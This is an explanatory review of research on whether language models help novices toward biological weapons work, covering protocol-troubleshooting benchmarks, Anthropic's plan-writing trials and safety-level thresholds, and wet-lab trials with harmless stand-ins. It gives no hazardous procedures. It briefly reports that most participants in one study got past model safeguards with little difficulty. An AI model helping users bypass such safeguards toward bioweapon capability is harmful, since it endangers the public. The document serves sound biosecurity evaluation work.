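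The cookbook lists every cause in this answer, but the answer adds a reason to pick one over the other three. If all four seemed equally likely and she tried one remedy a night, she would need two and a half nights on average to find the right one. A patient cook would therefore succeed even without the answer. In a laboratory, each attempt can take weeks and use up materials that are hard to replace, so a good diagnosis may determine whether someone succeeds at all.

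The answer also depended on her mentioning the phone call, which a beginner might have left out as irrelevant.

### How the tests work

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of over 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology from the research organisation FutureHouse (2024). The question writers changed or removed individual steps in published protocols, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Each question describes what went wrong and offers several remedies, and a program checks the answer against a key. Experts score 79% on ProtocolQA.

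Web search should help a lot with this task, because the unaltered protocol is public. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that a real attacker could just use the correct version. They also doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people make.

BioLP-bench (2024), by Igor Ivanov, has 800 test cases based on protocols for 11 common techniques. Each contains a planted mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes. The model must describe the fatal mistake in its own words, and a second language model grades the answer against the original and altered text. Experts find the mistake 38% of the time. Finding the original protocol online would help less than with ProtocolQA, because the searcher would see several differences and still have to know which one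 matters.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), by the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to the yoghurt problem. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about practical laboratory problems, such as a typical one that Seth Donoughe described to Time. They aimed for questions whose answers nobody could look up, and often drew on tacit knowledge. In the version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, so a model that reads only text can attempt fewer than half. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

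Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even though they could use the internet. This is good evidence that the questions are hard even with web search, but without a comparison group that had no internet, we can't tell how much searching helped.

The marking also explains some of the low score. More than one of the listed statements can be right, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no wrong one. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is

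0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

so an expert who is right about most things would still score 22%. With 84% accuracy on each statement, the score would be about 42%. A model can therefore score nearly twice as high as the experts on this test while being only somewhat more accurate than they are.

### Which models passed the experts

The table lists older models by release date. The scores come mainly from Ivanov, Shanghai AI Lab and Meta, and "level" means that the model's score is too close to the experts' to tell which is higher. The virology scores are for text-only questions, except for the score of OpenAI's o3. According to the test's developers, o3 beat 94% of the expert virologists.

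| Model | Released | ProtocolQA (experts 79%) | BioLP-bench (experts 38%) | Virology test (experts 22%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53%, below | 17%, below | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 48%, below | 7%, below | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 81%, level | 36%, level | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | – | above 94% of experts |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 77% or less | 45%, above | – |
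| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | April 2025 | below | 16%, below | 27%, level |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | May 2025 version | 77%, level | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | July 2025 | below | 13%, below | 26%, level |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | below | 25%, below | 41%, above |

Models from mid-2024 were far worse than the experts at finding errors, and models from 2023 appear to have been weaker still. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and it roughly matched the experts on both protocol tests. Ho and Berg tracked model scores on a wider set of public biology tests and found that models were mostly below the experts in early 2023 but clearly above them on most tests by mid-2025.

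Small gaps in the table mean little. Meta's version of ProtocolQA has 82 questions, so a score near 79% has a margin of about 9 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 82) ≈ 0.09

The human scores on the two tests also aren't equally hard to beat. Ivanov could only afford graduate students for BioLP-bench, whereas LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, used scientists with doctorates. A model that beats the "experts" on BioLP-bench has therefore beaten less experienced people than one that does so on ProtocolQA. The laboratories that tested the models also used different settings, and a strict grader would lower a model's score on BioLP-bench.

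Knowing biology and finding errors in a protocol seem to be quite different abilities. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86% on a multiple-choice quiz about hazardous biology, but found the fatal mistake in only 16% of BioLP-bench cases. Some of this gap comes from the format, because the quiz offers answers to choose from.

Ivanov is unsure what the tests measure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o found more than twice as many errors on BioLP-bench. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because the ProtocolQA scores stay close after correcting for them, at about 41% for GPT-4o and 35% for Claude. This correction assumes that each question has five options and that a model guesses whenever it doesn't have the answer. Ivanov wrote that "no one knows what causes this difference", so either score may be a poor measure of general skill at troubleshooting.

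*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test OpenAI built that avoids the problem of public protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to alter several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the resulting failure. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. Every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored below it.

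This result is compatible with the virology result because the threshold here is higher. A model has to beat about four in five of the experts to pass, so it could outscore the average expert and still fail. The result does suggest that the models did well on other tests partly because the published protocols were in their training data.

### Can a model put tacit knowledge into words?

Brent and McKelvey made the strongest claim about 2024's models. They held dialogues with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 405B about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right about Llama 3.1 405B, that help can't be withdrawn, because the model's weights are public.

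They argue that tacit knowledge is not a barrier, since people can break it down into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and a model can give guidance on each in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument from the University of Virginia, notes that by their definition knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it.

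Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no real scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, and he wrote down what he learned for others to follow. They think his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations people use with animal viruses.

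Breivik's case counts equally against the view that amateurs can't acquire practical skill from text and the view that they need a chatbot to do so, because he succeeded more than a decade before ChatGPT. He is an example of the internet-only baseline. But his is a single case, which the authors chose because he succeeded, and he worked with explosives. Aum's record suggests that written instructions take people further in chemistry than in biology.

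The argument is more convincing for what Sandbrink calls "weak" tacit knowledge, because a model that has read thousands of protocols and forum posts may well have picked up much of what people rarely write down. It is less convincing for physical skill, since many people have read accurate advice such as "Knead until the dough is smooth and elastic" and still baked a dense loaf.

Brent and McKelvey's result also seems to conflict with Ivanov's, in which GPT-4o missed the fatal mistake in 83% of cases, but they can both be right. Brent and McKelvey discussed a kind of work that researchers had already documented, and they could recognise a good answer. Ivanov gave the model a faulty text and left it to find the fault. A model may be able to explain a known procedure well and still be poor at noticing errors in one. If so, these 2024 models helped mostly by finding facts and combining sources,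 and the question is how much faster or better they did that than a search engine.

The dialogues don't show whether the models help people more than a web search does, because no users took part and nobody compared the models with a search. Peppin and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion about models of the same period, also say there was no detailed theory or data on how better access to information raises the risk across the whole chain from plan to attack. Accurate instructions from a chatbot don't provide that theory or data.

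In their June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey also objected that existing tests don't measure how a model might help people who are already skilled. The objection is fair because experts ask better questions and catch more of a model's errors.

### RAND's test of protocol writing

Another RAND team tested whether models can write a protocol themselves. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques that people could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. An automated grader scored the answers against rubrics the team had written.

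GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both from the first generation of older models, scored highest. Models that were better at general reasoning also tended to write better protocols. Persaud and colleagues concluded that a model can provide relevant instructions for common procedures.

This is weak evidence of uplift, because search engines already return protocols. The study compared models with one another, not with people who had only the internet. "Relevant" instructions may also be incomplete. Persaud and colleagues said their rubrics still needed to deal better with clarity and the order of the steps, and a protocol with all the right steps in the wrong order could fail completely.

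The paper's automated grader is more useful than its finding. In preliminary checks, the grader was about as accurate as human experts, so researchers might be able to use it to test each new model cheaply and often. Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study of its accuracy before anyone relies on it.

### From test scores to a novice's success

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI developers and concluded that the tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons". They think a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very hard to interpret because the tests leave out so much of the real work.

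That asymmetry makes the tests more informative about the models of 2023 and 2024 than about their successors. If GPT-4o usually couldn't find a fatal mistake in a written protocol, it probably couldn't dependably help a novice troubleshoot either. It could still have helped with some problems, and a better prompt might have improved its results. The tests don't support the same conclusion about o3 or gpt-oss-120b, which did better than virologists on the virology questions.

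A novice might still fail with help from a model that beats the experts on these tests. The novice has to notice the relevant details, which a test question already includes. In the yoghurt example, someone who says only "my yoghurt is runny" will get the cookbook's list back, unless the chatbot asks what was different about the two jars. The novice then has to judge whether the answer is right and carry it out.

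Ho and Berg discuss two more obstacles that written tests miss. One is physical skill, which they think sceptics may overrate, since expert virologists don't seem to treat it as much more important than other bottlenecks. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without being noticed. They also mention the counterargument that many people already have such access.

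They still see some value in the tests. They find the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative than LAB-Bench, because it targets practical knowledge and is much harder. If a model beats experts on this test, they think it is more credible that amateurs could gain important uplift. They also think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because nobody could rule out the danger.

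Developers have kept using the virology test but now describe more carefully what it measures. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test covers relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Others have tried to make the questions more realistic. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a test from the software company Benchling that uses real changes scientists made to published protocols. This addresses Ho and Berg's complaint about artificial errors, but not the one about physical work.

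Tests also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. An older model and a new one can therefore score similarly on an easy test but very differently on harder problems, which the researchers suspect matter more for real-world risk.

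SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of this criticism. It agrees that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that tests like the virology one still have an important place below them. That seems right, if only because a developer can run the same questions on every model, whereas a trial with people is slow and expensive. But a test that a model takes alone leaves out the user. Researchers can include users by giving the same questions to novices with and without a model, as later trials did, or by watching novices work in a real laboratory.

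## 2025: longer written tasks and planning

In 2025, written trials began to find gaps between people with a model and people with only the internet that were unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic published the first of these results that February. The trials used newer models than the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had published trials of GPT-4 and Llama 3 the year before.

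### Two days to write a plan

Participants in Anthropic's trials wrote detailed plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to a model. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

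Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its own employees and with outsiders from a company called Sepal, and gave all of them 12 hours over two days. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic hired outsiders through Sepal and another company, Mercor. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days.

| Model | Released | Participants | Internet only | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
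| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Sepal | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 |

These groups were smaller than OpenAI's groups of 25, but small groups are enough to detect a large effect. If the ±13 is the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people, the standard error of the gap between the Opus 4 and internet groups is 13 × √(2/9) ≈ 6 points. The 38-point gap is about six times that.

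Models may have begun to give a clear advantage slightly earlier, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic found that it did about as well in this trial as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, the company wrote that groups with either model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet, though it called these experiments small.

Deloitte changed the rubric between its trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4's lower ratio in the table doesn't necessarily mean it helped less. Under the updated rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 2.1 to 1.53. Ratios from such trials depend heavily on what the graders reward and are comparable only when the rubric is the same. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

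Every plan in these trials, written with or without a model, contained at least one critical failure, a mistake that would have ruined the attempt. That includes the best plan from the Claude 3.7 trials, by an Anthropic employee who scored 91%. But a person who could find and fix the mistakes would probably have less to fix in a plan that scored 91% than in one that scored 25%.

### How the ratios affected Anthropic's safeguards

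Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels. A model needs level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of this kind. Anthropic's analysis suggested that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk and the risk would stay acceptable at 2.8 or less. Anthropic derived these figures for a trial under real-world conditions, but applied them to written plans as a precaution.

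Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 2.1 was below the lower threshold, and Anthropic kept the model at level 2. But Anthropic warned of "a substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was also below 2.8, but Anthropic released Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. Deloitte's experts also found substantially increased risk in some parts of the acquisition process. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic counted as evidence for level 3. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on that task and stayed at level 2.

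Anthropic was right not to rely on the threshold alone. On the assumptions above, the standard error of each group's average is about 4.3 points, and the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) ≈ 0.19

so the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. The true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

The upper threshold was also impossible to reach. With an internet-only score of 25%, the ratio could not exceed 4 even if everyone with the model scored 100%. Another of Anthropic's criteria for the Claude 3.7 trials, an average score of 80% in the group with the model, was attainable. A company that sets its threshold as a ratio should first check what the internet-only group is likely to score.

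### Older Claude models in a 2026 trial

Anthropic gave experts a harder task in later trials. According to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Anthropic included groups that used older models in this trial. Every protocol in the trial had at least one critical failure. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) averaged 5.6 critical failures, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 6.6, and twelve with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

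Opus 4.5's users made fewer fatal mistakes than its successor's users, but the difference is probably not a good measure of the models. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days, while the others had three, and with ten people in each of the two groups, the difference may be chance. Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview group as significantly better than the internet-only group, which had six people. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the older models give this kind of expert any uplift.

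Protocols with an average of 5.6 critical failures are also far from working, so a model could improve them a great deal before any of them worked. If a person has the same independent chance of avoiding each of the 18 failures, that chance is 69%, and the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.69¹⁸, or about 1 in 800. On the same assumption, the average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of the protocols to have no critical failures.

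### Eight sets of biology tasks

Anthropic's trials each tested one company's models on one plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested several companies' models on multiple tasks. The study came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio. It appeared in February 2026 but used models from 2025, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Participants could switch between models and compare their answers. Once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

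Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet. This compares each person with themselves, so an unusually able participant raises the scores both with and without models. Alternating also avoids the flaw in Meta's hacking trial, in which everyone used the model second. Another 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, who could program in Python, usually did one coding task each, with or without models.

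The ten people worked on six of the eight task sets. Three were the Virology Capabilities Test and two similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. The others were LAB-Bench, a set of written questions called World Class Biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Participants had from 90 minutes to six hours per task. The programmers worked on ABC-Bench, which has three coding tasks of up to five hours, and Long-Form Virology, a design problem in several stages that took up to 13 hours.

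People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores, with the differences and ratios worked out from them:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
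| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is actually an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds rose by a factor of roughly

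(17/83) / (5/95) ≈ 3.9

which matches 4.16 once rounding is taken into account. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The gap is still large, and the interval is far from 1.

### How a low starting score inflates a ratio

The virology test has the highest ratio in the table, mainly because the internet-only score was so low. Its gain in points was smaller than that of the pathogen test or the coding task. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 added 38 points, more than the models added on the virology test, but the ratio was only 2.5 because the internet-only group scored 25%.

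The virology test's all-or-nothing marking helps explain the low first score. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). At 77% per statement, this rises to about 27% (0.77⁵). These figures are close to the test's two scores, so accuracy on single statements may have risen by a factor of only 1.4 while the score rose more than fivefold.

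Tossing a coin for each statement would score about 3%, so novices with only the internet may have been doing little better than guessing. The result still shows that the models helped novices answer these questions when web search barely did. But a ratio measured against a near-zero baseline doesn't carry over to tasks that people already do fairly well with only the internet.

### Novices, experts and models alone

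Experts had also answered four of the test sets with the internet but no model. Novices with models outscored them on three, including the pathogen test (41% to 31%) and the virology test (28% to 22%). The experts scored higher in molecular biology (33% to 25%).

This comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half on these tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. With equal time, the experts might have kept their lead on more of them. The result is still striking because people with degrees in subjects like English and film were competing with specialists on questions about laboratory work.

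The best model working alone often beat the people using models. It scored 49% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25% for model users, and 61% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42%. A person who copied that model's answers would have done better than the average participant, though nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

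Scores from a model alone can therefore overstate what its users achieve, at least while they are still learning to use it. A trial with such users may also understate how much the model could help someone more skilled.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with people using models scoring 28% and the best model alone scoring 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that some answers may have come from web pages that posted the exam's questions in full. A few participants found such pages, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early for that reason.

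### Weak points of the study

Ten people made nearly 400 attempts at the written and multiple-choice questions. That many attempts makes the result precise for those ten but gives little information about how much other people vary. If the ten happened to be poor at searching the web, the study would exaggerate the uplift for people in general. The coding tasks had only about 15 participants each.

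The internet-only score also depends on how hard people tried. Everyone knew whether they had a model, and someone without one might have expected to fail. Most people doing written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to secretly use a chatbot, but also little reason to persist. They could stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. A determined attacker might search for much longer.

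Participants submitted their best guess at regular intervals. On most sets, the scores of people with models kept improving, while the scores of people with only a search engine hardly moved. This is some evidence that the second group would not catch up if they had longer, at least over a few hours.

On the virology test, novices with o3 were almost bound to outperform people who could only look things up, because the test targets questions that nobody can look up and o3 had already beaten most experts on it. Ho and Berg found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of this kind, so the problem extends beyond virology. The study is more useful for showing how much of a model's ability carries over to its users than for estimating uplift on the tasks an attacker would face.

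Long-Form Virology was the task most like a real project, and the only set on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key published paper at the start, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the help models give on a project like this comes from finding the right document. But if the 15 participants split evenly, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so they had to drop the matching criteria when scoring the final stage.

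### What the models helped with

Participants most often said the most useful help they got was explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%). Only 12% chose spotting errors. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that error correction explains more of the improvement. They used a language model to label the participants' notes, and estimated from the labels that major corrections were 37 percentage points more common in notes by people who had models.

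That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 67 points. The raw shares of participants who recorded such a correction were much closer, at 17% with models and 10% without, though Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing these shares directly. The multiple-choice tests are better evidence about error correction, since many of their questions are about what went wrong in an experiment.

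The notes also show that users' impressions can be misleading. On one coding task, a participant without a model wrote that web searches felt "completely ineffective" and described watching a whole video course to understand one algorithm. Another participant, who had models, "didn't particularly feel stuck at any point". Both groups scored zero on that task. Across the study, when people said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% with models and 35% without. Even with a model, novices who felt completely sure were wrong more than half the time, which could ruin a project with many steps.

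Unlike Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues used models with their safeguards on. They report that 89.6% of model users had little difficulty getting past the safeguards. But this figure counts everyone whose notes gave no sign of difficulty, including any who had difficulty but didn't mention it. About a quarter of the notes recorded a refusal. The percentages also fit a total of 77 rather than the study's 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

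### Feasible protocols

A higher score is only indirect evidence that someone could succeed, so it helps to count how many people write something that could work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a study in which the institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with leading models as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

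The institute rates model-written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked these ratings by carrying out some of the protocols in a laboratory. A "feasible" rating therefore means more than a score on paper alone, although a novice may still fail at a protocol that skilled staff can carry out.

The practical effect of the 4.7 figure depends on how many people succeeded with only the internet, which the institute doesn't report. If 5% did, about 20% succeeded with a model, a fourfold increase. If 40% did, about 76% succeeded with a model, less than a twofold increase. The report also doesn't name the models people used, though it covers only models released by October 2025.

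The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's trial, in which even biologists with doctorates could not write a protocol without a critical failure, probably because the two tests used different standards. Anthropic's graders looked for 18 fatal mistakes in a procedure the company chose for its difficulty, so a protocol could have every essential component and still fail. Studies differ in what they mean by "feasible" and "critical failure".

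### What changed after GPT-4

The simplest explanation for the larger gaps is that models improved. Newer models such as o3 can reason at length before they answer, and several can search the web. GPT-4 could do neither in OpenAI's trial. The UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible protocols by themselves in late 2024. Anthropic's trials also support this explanation. Deloitte scored three models with the same rubric, and the ratio ranged from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Opus 4, released three months later.

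It is harder to say which improvement mattered. Retrieval would explain why the models' advantage disappeared when everyone had the key virology paper, but not why they helped with questions written so that a web search wouldn't answer them. Reasoning can't be the full explanation either. In Anthropic's planning trial, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning mode, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of weapons-related questions, graders found that its reasoning mode often didn't seem to improve the answers.

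The trials also changed in length, scoring and participants. OpenAI's participants typically spent about three hours on five tasks, whereas Anthropic's had up to two days for one plan, which left more time to question a model and follow up on its answers. Length alone doesn't produce uplift, though. RAND's teams had seven weeks, and the models of summer 2023 did not improve their plans. Scoring moved from OpenAI's rule that one early mistake cancelled later credit to Deloitte's rubric and the answer keys of multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's students had all taken university biology, while most of the ten people who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues had studied the humanities or social sciences, and people who start with less knowledge have more to gain.

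Separating these causes would require a trial that varies one at a time. Researchers could give one group GPT-4, a second group o3 and a third only the internet, and have all three write the same two-day plan. If both the GPT-4 and o3 groups did much better than the internet-only group, the 2024 trials probably missed a real effect because of their design. If only the o3 group did, the difference came from the models. No published trial has done this, and companies eventually retire old closed models. Researchers could still use Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, as the older model because its weights are public.

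## 2025 and 2026: novices in a real laboratory

Even a high-scoring written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Two studies tested this by having novices work in a real laboratory, some with language models and some with only the internet. One was a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and the other was a trial with 153 people by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Neither found a significant difference in how many people finished the procedure, although the groups with models did better at most of the steps.

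### Ten people at Los Alamos

In July 2024, Los Alamos began working with OpenAI to assess how GPT-4o could help people with laboratory tasks (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, 2024). The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used a later model, o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet and five to use only the internet. They encouraged the o1 group to use a "deep research" mode.

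The task was to get a common bacterium to make a harmless human protein. It took three days, each day's work depended on the day before, and people who failed could try once more. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt the count was four against three. A laboratory test then found the protein in the samples of three people with o1 and two without. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success for the internet-only group on the second attempt, but its table of individual results has two.)

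Ten people are far too few to learn much from these counts. If four of the ten would have finished on the first attempt whatever they used, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. The confirmed results could not have reached statistical significance, because two people succeeded with only the internet, and even five successes out of five with o1 would then have given a p-value of 0.08.

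Help from staff further complicates the comparison. When participants got stuck, an expert assisted them, for example with wording another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. This suited a pilot meant to find out where people fail, but the internet-only group also got this help, which a lone attacker wouldn't have. The researchers warned against taking their control group's fairly good results as ground truth.

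The observations are more informative than the counts. While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text. It also gave them confident instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Someone following the manufacturer's manual would not have looked for one. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but its answers were so detailed that participants said reading them slowed their work.

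The Los Alamos team concluded that because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation, studies like this should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how a model helps or hinders. The red button is a good reason to watch people closely. But variation between people is a reason to use larger random groups, since with five people in each, nobody can tell whether the o1 group was simply more able. The team's recommendation to divide a procedure into separate segments that everyone attempts is more convincing, because a failure on the first day then doesn't hide what a person could have done on the third.

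### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100.

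The study randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they were released in August. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Firewalls then blocked all known language models for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

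The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours in the laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and multiplying
- molecular cloning, in which they had to join the right pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy the result
- producing a harmless virus in cells
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

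Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", a model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic code. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but gave them no protocols. Participants had to pick materials from a long inventory that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

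These are the success rates. The rates for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement follow from the ratios and differences in the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
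| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The researchers had named the core sequence in advance as the main outcome, and one more person succeeded at it in the internet-only group than in the other group. Every interval in the table includes 1. Cell culture came closest to significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025).

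How much weight that 0.025 deserves depends on whether to correct for multiple tests, the question that divided OpenAI and Marcus. The researchers tested four tasks besides the core sequence and made no correction, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Counting only the people who stayed can also undo the benefit of random assignment, though the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 with models and 12 without.

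Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the tasks are related, so that results on one inform the estimate for another, and it allows for differences in people's ability. It estimates that someone with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Under the same assumptions, the probability that language models help at all is 85.5%.

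Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not carry out a whole project. The researchers supplied the laboratory, the materials and the DNA for virus production, so someone who failed at cloning could still attempt to produce the virus. They also made the cloning easier than it would be in practice. A real attacker, with or without a chatbot, would have to do the harder cloning and obtain the laboratory and materials alone.

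### Where the models helped and where they failed

Success rates don't show how far the unsuccessful people got. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning.

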